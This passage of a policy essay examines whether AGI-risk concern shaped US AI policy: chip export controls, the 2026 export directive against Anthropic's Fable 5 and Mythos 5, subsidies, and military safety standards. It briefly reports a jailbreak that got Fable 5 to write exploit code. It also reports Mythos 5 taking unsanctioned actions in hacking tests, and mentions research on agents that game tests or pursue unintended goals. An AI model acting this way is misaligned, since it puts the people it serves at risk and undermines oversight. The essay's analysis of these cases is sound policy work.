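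The reply's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons is less convincing. In that comparison, the best policy is to stop other countries from getting the bomb while working with them on reactor safety and waste. Non-proliferation makes sense for nuclear weapons because the existing nuclear powers can mostly keep their own warheads from going off by accident. It is unclear whether even the first holder of a misaligned AGI could control it, and limiting AGI to one holder would not help if that holder lost control.

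The reply concedes to Qian that stopping Chinese companies from developing frontier models unnecessarily hampers engagement, because models at the time seemed well short of dangerous. It suggests refusing to sell China chips but letting Chinese companies rent them through the cloud, with some monitoring for dangerous uses. Chinese developers could then keep working, and American companies could cut them off if necessary. In November 2026, the US government restricted renting too.

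### The chip controls in late 2026

American policy had changed direction several times by then. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and put new controls on some models' weights. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had also stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits, a decision it reversed three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

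The administration later approved sales of the H200, a more powerful chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), pressed staff to speed up those approvals. But on 14 July 2026 Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. The permissive policy therefore had little effect for a while, though buyers can plan differently if they expect more approvals instead of a ban.

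The current rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.
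- Most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that buyers there will divert the chips to China.
- The government formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. The threshold applies across linked data centres, so a company can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence or stop.

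None of these changes places any requirement on American developers, either to do alignment research or in how they use the lead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains the rule as a way to stop companies evading existing limits on sensitive technology. The wording of its title is weak evidence that anyone had superintelligence in mind. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that agencies have had to use that term for all AI since September, although some still don't.

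It also discloses that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. The reason for this arrangement is unclear, but the arrangement suggests that the White House wanted tighter limits than BIS would have produced.

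There are few estimates of what the controls have achieved. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, which is more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The firm has also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule, and it expects that Chinese laboratories may train models at home and run them overseas.

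The 1.5-gigawatt estimate shows a big leak, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because without them China might have bought several times as much. It also doesn't measure the lead in months, which the "buys time" argument requires. The November rule is too recent to have affected any model's capability. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. They may be right, but supporters of "buying time" need only a delay.

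The controls have also expanded beyond their original purpose. In 2022 the Biden administration justified them by citing weapons design and promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that they have gradually widened to cover large parts of the chip industry. Morrison Foerster now describes their aim as limiting Chinese companies' ability to build frontier AI for both military and civilian purposes. That aim fits a concern that China will reach AGI first much better than a concern about weapons design. If officials were motivated by the concern about AGI, presenting the controls as a security measure didn't stop them from getting the broad restrictions they wanted.

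### If AGI is far off

The case for strict controls is weaker the further away AGI is. If AGI is two years away, a one-year delay could decide who reaches it first, and China has little time to build up its own chip industry. If it is fifteen years away, the delay will have run out long before it matters, and Chinese chipmakers will have spent those years selling to customers who can't buy American chips. Someone who expects AGI to take that long can sensibly prefer that Chinese companies keep depending on Nvidia and paying for its research.

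Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued to President Trump in 2025 that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on the United States. Phenomenal World (2025) credits Huang's personal lobbying for Trump's decision to drop the H20 ban. Huang's argument works only if AGI is fairly distant, because dependence is of little use if China can build AGI with the chips before the United States can exploit that dependence. But a president can accept the argument without holding any view about AGI. The public case for the sales was about dependence and business. Although the policy assumes that AGI is fairly distant, no one has documented that doubt about AGI motivated it.

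People outside government make the assumption explicit. Brookings, for example, tied looser controls to superintelligence not being imminent. On a forum for effective altruists, alesziegler likewise distinguished people who are unsure how near superintelligence is from those who are confident it isn't coming soon, and asked what each group should think of easing the controls.

In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, describes a dilemma much older than AI. Weak controls let adversaries get technology with military uses, while strict ones cost American companies revenue and encourage other countries to develop alternatives. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption, among others. He concludes that advancing faster than competitors has always been a better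 answer than trying to hold them back.

That advice is sensible for most technologies. But for someone who fears losing control of AGI, developing it faster is itself the danger, and slowing a rival helps only if the leader also slows down. Whether the advice is sound therefore depends on whether AGI is an ordinary prize or a hazard to whoever develops it.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and came with strong safeguards against hacking and other misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

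At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer the models. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

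Officials and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the export controls. An administration official told Axios that another company had reported a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, and turned to export controls when Anthropic refused. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

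The report came from Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

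One anonymous source gave another account, connecting the order to fears that a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic said the government had never raised this concern. Hoefer (2026) also notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a security researcher who had seen the underlying work regarded it as defensive research, not a jailbreak. Some people suspected a grudge, because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models.

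The government relented in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI said it would first release its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and access returned the next day.

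In exchange, Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

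These terms all deal with misuse or security, not with what the model might do of its own accord. Four weeks later, Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions that UK AISI recorded in its hacking tests. The government had just spent 18 days on this model, with the company's full attention, and nothing in the published terms would have revealed the problem. Officials may not have been able to find it in that time, but they don't appear to have asked whether the model might take unsanctioned actions.

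### A transfer or a service?

Export law works best when one party sends an identifiable item to another. An engineer in Virginia who wants to email a missile design to a firm in Milan, for example, knows what is being sent and to whom, and can apply for a licence beforehand. Showing the file to an Italian colleague in Virginia also counts as an export to Italy, known as a "deemed export".

Suppose a Canadian who works for a bank in Ohio asks the bank's coding assistant to tidy up a program. The assistant automatically passes the request to Fable 5. Anthropic can see that the request came from the bank, but not who typed it. The model's weights stay on the same server throughout, and the Canadian receives only a corrected program. Hoefer asks whether the export in such a case is the weights, the act of answering, or the capability itself. If answering is the export, nearly every answer might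 need checking. A foreigner might need a licence for any request, even one for a recipe, if the export is the capability.

These problems explain why an order about foreigners also shut out Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm advised companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call the models, because a foreign employee could reach the models indirectly through them.

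The June directive and the November chip rule both concern online services, but the directive had no object with a seller and a buyer to which a licence could be attached. The November rule, which concerns renting computing power, avoids most of this difficulty by attaching the licence to the chips that the data centre buys.

The legal basis was also awkward. The government did not publish the order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce regularly sends these "is-informed" letters about sales of chips or equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had not used one to cover every foreigner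 in the world. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later confirmed to Congress that the June order was an is-informed letter and that it had not gone through the review by other departments that an ordinary licence gets.

The government therefore had to address a worry about hacking with a power meant for weapons of mass destruction. The resulting order restricted only foreigners, although an American criminal could have used Amazon's technique just as easily. It protected against American hackers only because Anthropic could not tell its American customers from its foreign ones.

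### Added risk or any sensitive capability?

Hoefer distinguishes two ways for a government to decide which models to control. It can judge a model by how much it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools, or it can control any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of what else is available.

The added-risk approach leads to few controls and spares American companies the cost of withholding what anyone can get elsewhere. But it requires officials to keep up with what every other model in the world can do, and it may lead them to act only after a capability has spread and can't be taken back. The capability approach is simpler to administer and more cautious, but it is broad, since nearly every frontier model can do something sensitive. Hoefer suspects that agencies will move towards the broader approach, whether or not it is better, because added risk is hard to judge.

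Anthropic argued that the jailbreak added almost no risk because Haiku 4.5 could already do what the jailbreak made Fable 5 do. It also claimed that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But the added risk depends on what officials were assessing. Even if this jailbreak added almost none, the underlying model added a lot, since Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. An official concerned with added risk could still have acted after taking one small gap in the safeguards as a warning of larger ones.

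It is hard to tell which approach the government took. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model", and attributed such assessments to CAISI. The government has not published a standard that connects CAISI's findings to any restriction. A consistent policy of controlling capability would probably have covered OpenAI's models too, but the government issued an order to Anthropic and only a request to OpenAI.

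Either approach could miss loss of control, because both are based on what an adversary could do with the model. To cover a model that attacks people without instructions, a government would have to restrict models based on their own conduct as well. Even then, an export order would not stop the developer from running the model in its own country.

### The missing law

Critics of the directive agree that it was a poor tool, but for different reasons. CEPA, a think tank, calls the ban irrelevant to the cyber risks it was supposed to address and thinks it damaged confidence in the United States as a supplier. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Axios (*Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026) that customers would now expect the government to treat future OpenAI and Google models as security risks too. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*,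 a forum post, complains that the government singled out the developer known for caring most about safety, after it accepted unusually strict limits and drew attention to the dangers of its own model. If other developers conclude that disclosing risks could lead to an export ban, they may disclose less, which would make loss of control harder to detect.

However, the charge of distortion fails on its first condition, because there is no evidence that concern about AGI motivated the officials who wrote the June letter. They were worried about hacking, and possibly about China, and said so, at least to reporters. The order's unusual form came from the statute they used.

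The administration used export controls because it had no better tool. The executive order of 2 June had avoided licensing. Axios reports that David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, had secured that omission because he feared the largest laboratories would turn a licensing system to their own advantage. Ten days after the order, the administration asked a company to pause a release. The company declined, and the remaining option was a power that Congress had written for other purposes. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a later post by Lutnick about working to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which sounds much like licensing.

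Critics of reframing could reply that the law is missing because legislators have heard AI described for years as a matter of trade and national security, and so they use trade and security tools. The bills before Congress give this some support. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes a bipartisan proposal that would give BIS clear authority over exports of AI systems. The proposal would have given the June directive a stronger legal basis, but it would still have based restrictions on nationality rather than on whether a model was safe.

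But politics explains the gap more directly. The administration could have created a licensing system in June but declined because of how it expected licensing to affect the industry. Kessler told Congress in July that more regulation did not mean more national security. When asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process. Officials who think like this have the words for a safety law but prefer a voluntary system backed by a threat.

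In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute granting that power would avoid the question of what counts as an export and could treat American and foreign users alike. Whether it covered loss of control would depend on how Congress defined "unsafe". A definition that mentioned only jailbreaks would have cleared Mythos 5, just as Lutnick did. For now, the legal basis for restricting models is, if anything, weaker than it was in June, because the November rule deleted the export category for model weights. The next time Commerce wants to restrict a finished model, it will probably have to send another private letter.

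## Did AGI concern produce subsidies and deregulation?

Unlike chip controls, which slow a rival, subsidies and lighter rules speed up AI development at home. Critics charge that worry about AGI thereby increased the danger. Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* makes a similar argument, that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. According to the essay in The Cairo Review, Washington paired slowing China with helping American companies pursue AGI.

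### Chip factories

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for American chip factories, mostly grants that the Commerce Department negotiates project by project and pays out as companies meet their targets. It also created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chipmaking. According to Ruby Scanlon's comment in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the Trump administration's AI plan, companies planned nearly $450 billion of investment over four years, more than in the previous three decades combined.

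The act's supporters had enough reasons to back it without AGI. Chip shortages had idled car factories during the pandemic, Taiwan made most of the best chips, and new factories meant jobs in many congressional districts. Buchanan himself did not count the act as AGI policy. Some grants went to makers of older chips for cars and military aircraft, which a plan to reach AGI first would hardly have needed.

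The Trump administration kept the programme for much the same reasons. In its plan, the administration promises "thousands of high-paying jobs" and protection from foreign disruption of supply chains, and asks the Commerce Department to remove unrelated policy conditions from the grants. More American chip factories may still bring AGI closer, but that would be a side effect of industrial policy.

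### Data centres and federal land

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Its introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan. These are recommendations to federal agencies, so most needed further orders, rules or money to take effect.

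The plan would help data centres mainly through faster permitting and access to land. A developer that needs a federal permit may have to wait for an environmental review. The plan recommends new "categorical exclusions", which spare a whole type of project the full review because such projects normally do little environmental harm. It would also open FAST-41, a fast-track permitting process for large infrastructure, to all eligible data centres, and have agencies with a lot of land look for sites for data centres and their power stations. This help is hard to value in dollars because a company gains mostly by starting earlier.

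The plan's stated reasons are that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built up its grid, and that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. There is little sign that an unstated worry about AGI motivated the plan. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, said that winning the race means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

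But the idea of using federal land predated the plan. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to make federal sites available for AI data centres. According to Transformer, his officials were thinking about AGI by then, so this may well have contributed to the order.

Anthropic, founded by researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace, also wanted faster permits. *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan*, which the company published, argued that without them American developers might move their data centres abroad. Janet Egan of CNAS cites Anthropic's estimate that a single frontier model would need 5 gigawatts by 2028, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. Both Anthropic's fear that China will reach powerful AI first and its need for electricity would lead it to ask for faster permits, and nothing in its request shows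 how much each mattered.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into one AI platform. Researchers are to use this "Genesis Mission" for problems ranging from nuclear fusion to semiconductor manufacturing. In the order, Trump describes a race for "global technology dominance" and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (White House, 2025).

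Genesis mostly applies AI to scientific research, so it does not appear to be the Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI that a congressional commission had proposed a year earlier. A government that wanted to build AGI itself would have to train general-purpose models at least as capable as the companies' own.

The sums are also too small. FedScoop reports $320 million of investments announced in December 2025, at least another $293 million for research teams, and a request to Congress for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in the 2027 budget. Transformer reports that Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some of the Genesis money may also replace funding for other research. The Department of Energy named Genesis as a primary focus but asked for $7.1 billion for its Office of Science in 2027, $1.1 billion less than the year before.

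### Pressure on the states

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Three weeks later the Action Plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money. It also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS saw the funding recommendation as an attempt to achieve something similar to the moratorium, and expected its effect to depend on how broadly officials read "AI-related". By November the White House was threatening to withdraw federal aid from states that regulated AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to speed AI-driven research* (2025). The order directing lawsuits against state laws followed in December.

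Of these measures, this one most frustrates people who fear loss of control, because California's and New York's laws are among the few in America that mention that risk. Those people largely opposed it. Senator Cruz, a leading advocate of federal restraint, put beating China ahead of regulating AI, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported. His earlier complaint about "safety" standards and censorship also does not suggest that he privately feared misaligned AGI.

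### What companies asked for

There is much better evidence that companies used the race with China to get what they wanted. Transformer's article draws on a paper, then forthcoming, that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. They trace the race argument through the industry's public statements, such as advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress, and compare it with the policies and contracts the companies were seeking. This can establish who made the argument and what they stood to gain, but not how many officials it persuaded.

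Some of the examples are defence contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale received a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and the software company Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon might have bought the software anyway, so the contracts are better evidence that the companies had a motive to make the argument than that the argument influenced spending.

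Companies have also invoked China when arguing against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said SB 1047, the California safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every proposal. One of these was to relax copyright limits on training data, which has no obvious connection to a fear of losing control of AGI.

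The argument seems to persuade some officials. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, said that policymakers who favoured regulation changed their position when China came up, according to Responsible Statecraft. The same article quotes Hashim saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". But Andreessen was describing his own success, and Hashim helped to write the paper behind Transformer's article, so neither is an independent source.

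*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) comes closer to observing the effect. It sorts what speakers said in Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 into recurring themes. Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated development to American values, and several senators then made the same link. IBM's Christina Montgomery, for example, asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Such a law could cover a biased hiring tool but would not cover a model that escapes during training. The senators may have held these views before the witnesses spoke, so the order of speakers is only modest evidence of influence.

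### Would industry have needed the help?

Companies were using the race argument before most of Washington had heard of AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about Facebook's misuse of personal data, warned that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He made this argument without help from people worried about extinction, some of whom were warning against race rhetoric. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) argued that such rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, even without an actual race.

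Industry also has other arguments against regulation that work just as well. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* catalogued the ways AI companies influence regulation. It found 249 cases, in which the most prominent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape, according to Irish Tech News' *Big AI's control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. Lobbyists could have made these arguments against SB 1047 even if nobody had ever mentioned AGI or China.

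People worried about AGI did add the idea that one country could win the race permanently. A company that falls behind in an ordinary commercial race can catch up, but if the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance, a country a few months behind might never catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2024 for an "entente" of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' chips, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Both were open about how powerful they expected AI to become, so they were not recasting that concern as something else. Both also regarded an authoritarian victory as a danger in itself, and a faster build-out is a direct response to that danger.

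Altman had made a similar argument in 2017. According to the *New Yorker*, he told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI later raised billions of dollars, mainly from private investors.

The order of events supports the argument that industry would have won subsidies and deregulation without AGI concern. The idea that the AI race has a finish line had most influence under Biden, whose main response was to restrict chip exports. The broad push for deregulation came under Trump, several of whose advisers rejected the idea of imminent AGI but still described AI as a race. Phenomenal World gives a commercial reason for the change: American technology companies had earned as much as they could under the chip controls and were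 looking for customers abroad.

Critics can answer that years of talk about AGI had, by 2025, made the race seem obvious even to people who doubted AGI. That is possible, though it would be hard to detect in officials' stated reasons. The harm could also continue after people stop making the original argument. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story takes hold. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening line made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China.

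### Safety standards in military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of existential risk and an arms race has lowered safety standards for military AI. Unlike most critics of reframing, they would not be reassured if officials spoke more openly about AGI, because they see such talk as part of the cause.

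The argument starts from the engineering of dangerous machinery. Engineers cannot call a system safe until somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Engineers then build to a numerical target. At the strictest of four standard levels, for instance, a safety system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

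No one has set such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations used their own terms instead. In engineering, a "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI developers now apply the term to general claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or a setting. The supposed race also makes delay look more dangerous than a faulty system. The armed forces therefore adopt general-purpose models based on broad capability tests, which provide little evidence of how a model will perform when it helps to choose targets.

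Khlaaf and Myers West's main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate AI models for military use. They say it tested capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and that it ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

The account of what the armed forces should be testing is persuasive, but the evidence that the industry's language influenced the Pentagon's choices is weak. It rests on the resemblance between the two, not on testimony or documents from the people who made those choices. The argument also conflates the wish to beat China with the fear that AI will escape human control. The wish to beat China is an obvious reason for generals to hurry, but fear of losing control is a reason to wait, unless they also believe that China will build the dangerous system first.

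The Pentagon was pushing to adopt AI quickly before existential risk became a common subject in Washington. In 2019 Defence Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military on AI. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite Vice President Vance's remark that "hand-wringing about safety" will not win the AI future. They think talk of alignment had separated the word "safety" from things like the reliability of power plants and made it easy to dismiss. They may be right, but Vance was rejecting the people who worry about existential risk, not acting on their concerns. A contracting document that waived a reliability test because of the race to AGI would be much stronger evidence that AGI concern led to deregulation.

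### Money for interpretability and control

The Action Plan also contains a proposal that many alignment researchers had wanted. It says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and that their unpredictability makes them hard to use in defence and other areas where "lives are at stake". It therefore recommends a programme to "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability means working out why a model behaves as it does, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail.

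The programme, AI Forge, followed in June 2026. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for universities that want to take part, is full of military language, but much of the research it describes is alignment research. One project is to build sealed environments on the assumption that an agent may have learned goals its operators did not intend. Another deals with agents that recognise when they are being tested and game the test. The guide also refers to "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". It lists "rigorous certification standards" among the military requirements that commercial AI does not yet meet. At least one part of the Pentagon, then, has not abandoned the kind of standard that Khlaaf and Myers West defend.

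The programme is evidence that a security argument can win funding for work on misalignment, even in a plan that argues for speed, but it doesn't offset the rest of that plan. The awards are $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year, according to Granted AI (2026), a website about research funding. Twenty of the largest would cost $60 million, a twentieth of what the Energy Department wants for AI supercomputers in 2027. The NSF also says that such research can speed up the adoption of AI by industry and government, so if it succeeds, each system would be easier to control but more systems would be in use.

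### Which measures could count as distortion?

The CHIPS Act grants, the Genesis Mission and the pressure on state laws do not count as distortion on this evidence, because no one has shown that concern about AGI motivated the people responsible. They had enough other reasons to act, including supply chains, jobs, scientific prestige and the wishes of the industry.

Faster permits and federal land for data centres could be partial examples. Concern about AGI probably influenced Biden's order and Anthropic's support for the later measures, and both faster permits and federal land help companies build more capable models sooner. As with chip controls, these measures fit the concern of someone who feared that China would reach AGI first. The charge that reframing distorted policy holds only against a supporter who mainly feared misalignment, argued for data centres by talking about China, and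 got them with no safety conditions attached. There may have been such people in the government or the companies, but nobody has yet identified one whose argument changed the policy.

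## What happened when people spoke of superintelligence openly?

If reframing distorted AI policy, people who say openly that they fear losing control of AI should propose tools that fit that fear better. If the defenders of reframing are right, those people should also have less success. Recent arguments about superintelligence provide a rough test of both predictions. Since 2025, campaigners, legislators, AI companies and the Trump administration have all used the word "superintelligence" in public, though they have not all meant the same thing by it.

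### How the public reacts to talk of extinction

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a randomised, preregistered trial in March 2026 to find out which harms from AI make people want to act. Its 3,467 British participants read about different harms, and the researchers scored each harm out of 100 for how willing it made readers to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction, the lowest, 14. These scores are positions on an index, not percentages of readers willing to act. The trial also measured actual behaviour, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

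This supports campaigners who want to attract many people and would rather talk about something other than extinction. It is less relevant to what American officials did, because they justified their policies by citing weapons, hackers and China, not water use or jobs. Someone who wants to act on a data centre's water use also does not necessarily support a rule about models that evade control. The answers may also shift with the news. The researchers noticed that anger about child safety rose during a week of heavy press coverage of Grok, xAI's chatbot, undressing people in photographs.

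Critics of extinction talk often object that it distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, as a cause of immediate problems such as bias, or as beneficial, and rated how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

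Seeing a few headlines on one occasion is weak exposure compared with years of news coverage. The experiments also measured worry, and a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can deal with both. If a committee devotes its only AI hearing of the spring to extinction, it can't use that hearing to examine biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both.

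The two studies are compatible. People who hear that AI might kill everyone do seem to become more concerned about it, but that concern doesn't readily turn into action, perhaps because there is so little an ordinary person can do about it. Campaigners' experience fits this. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. (Signing a petition is a good deal easier than going to London.)

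Neither study tested officials, who were the audience for most of the reframing. The chip controls came from a handful of White House staff who had to convince the national security adviser, not the public. Officials have access to intelligence and experts that the public doesn't, but they have more to lose by sounding foolish, so they could be easier or harder to persuade than a British survey panel.

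### The dispute over plain speech

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advocates are too timid with officials. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urges people who care about the danger, especially those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe. He argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If an advocate mentions extinction apologetically, they learn that it is an embarrassing worry, but they tend to engage seriously when the advocate treats it as an ordinary, sensible one.

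Part of Soares's evidence was the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Former national security officials endorsed it before it came out, which is surprising given the title. But people who agree to endorse a book are not a representative sample of officials, and an endorsement doesn't commit anyone to a vote.

Another argument for plain speech is that listeners may judge the size of a danger by the size of the request. If an advocate privately expects a catastrophe but asks only for a reporting duty, on the grounds that criminals might misuse AI, the listener may assume the danger is modest. If the advocate asks for a development limit a year later, the listener may reasonably wonder what has changed.

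ControlAI, a London campaign group, has come closest to trying Soares's advice on legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes how the group's staff talked directly about extinction in meetings with members of the British and devolved parliaments. A team of three later persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back the group's campaign publicly.

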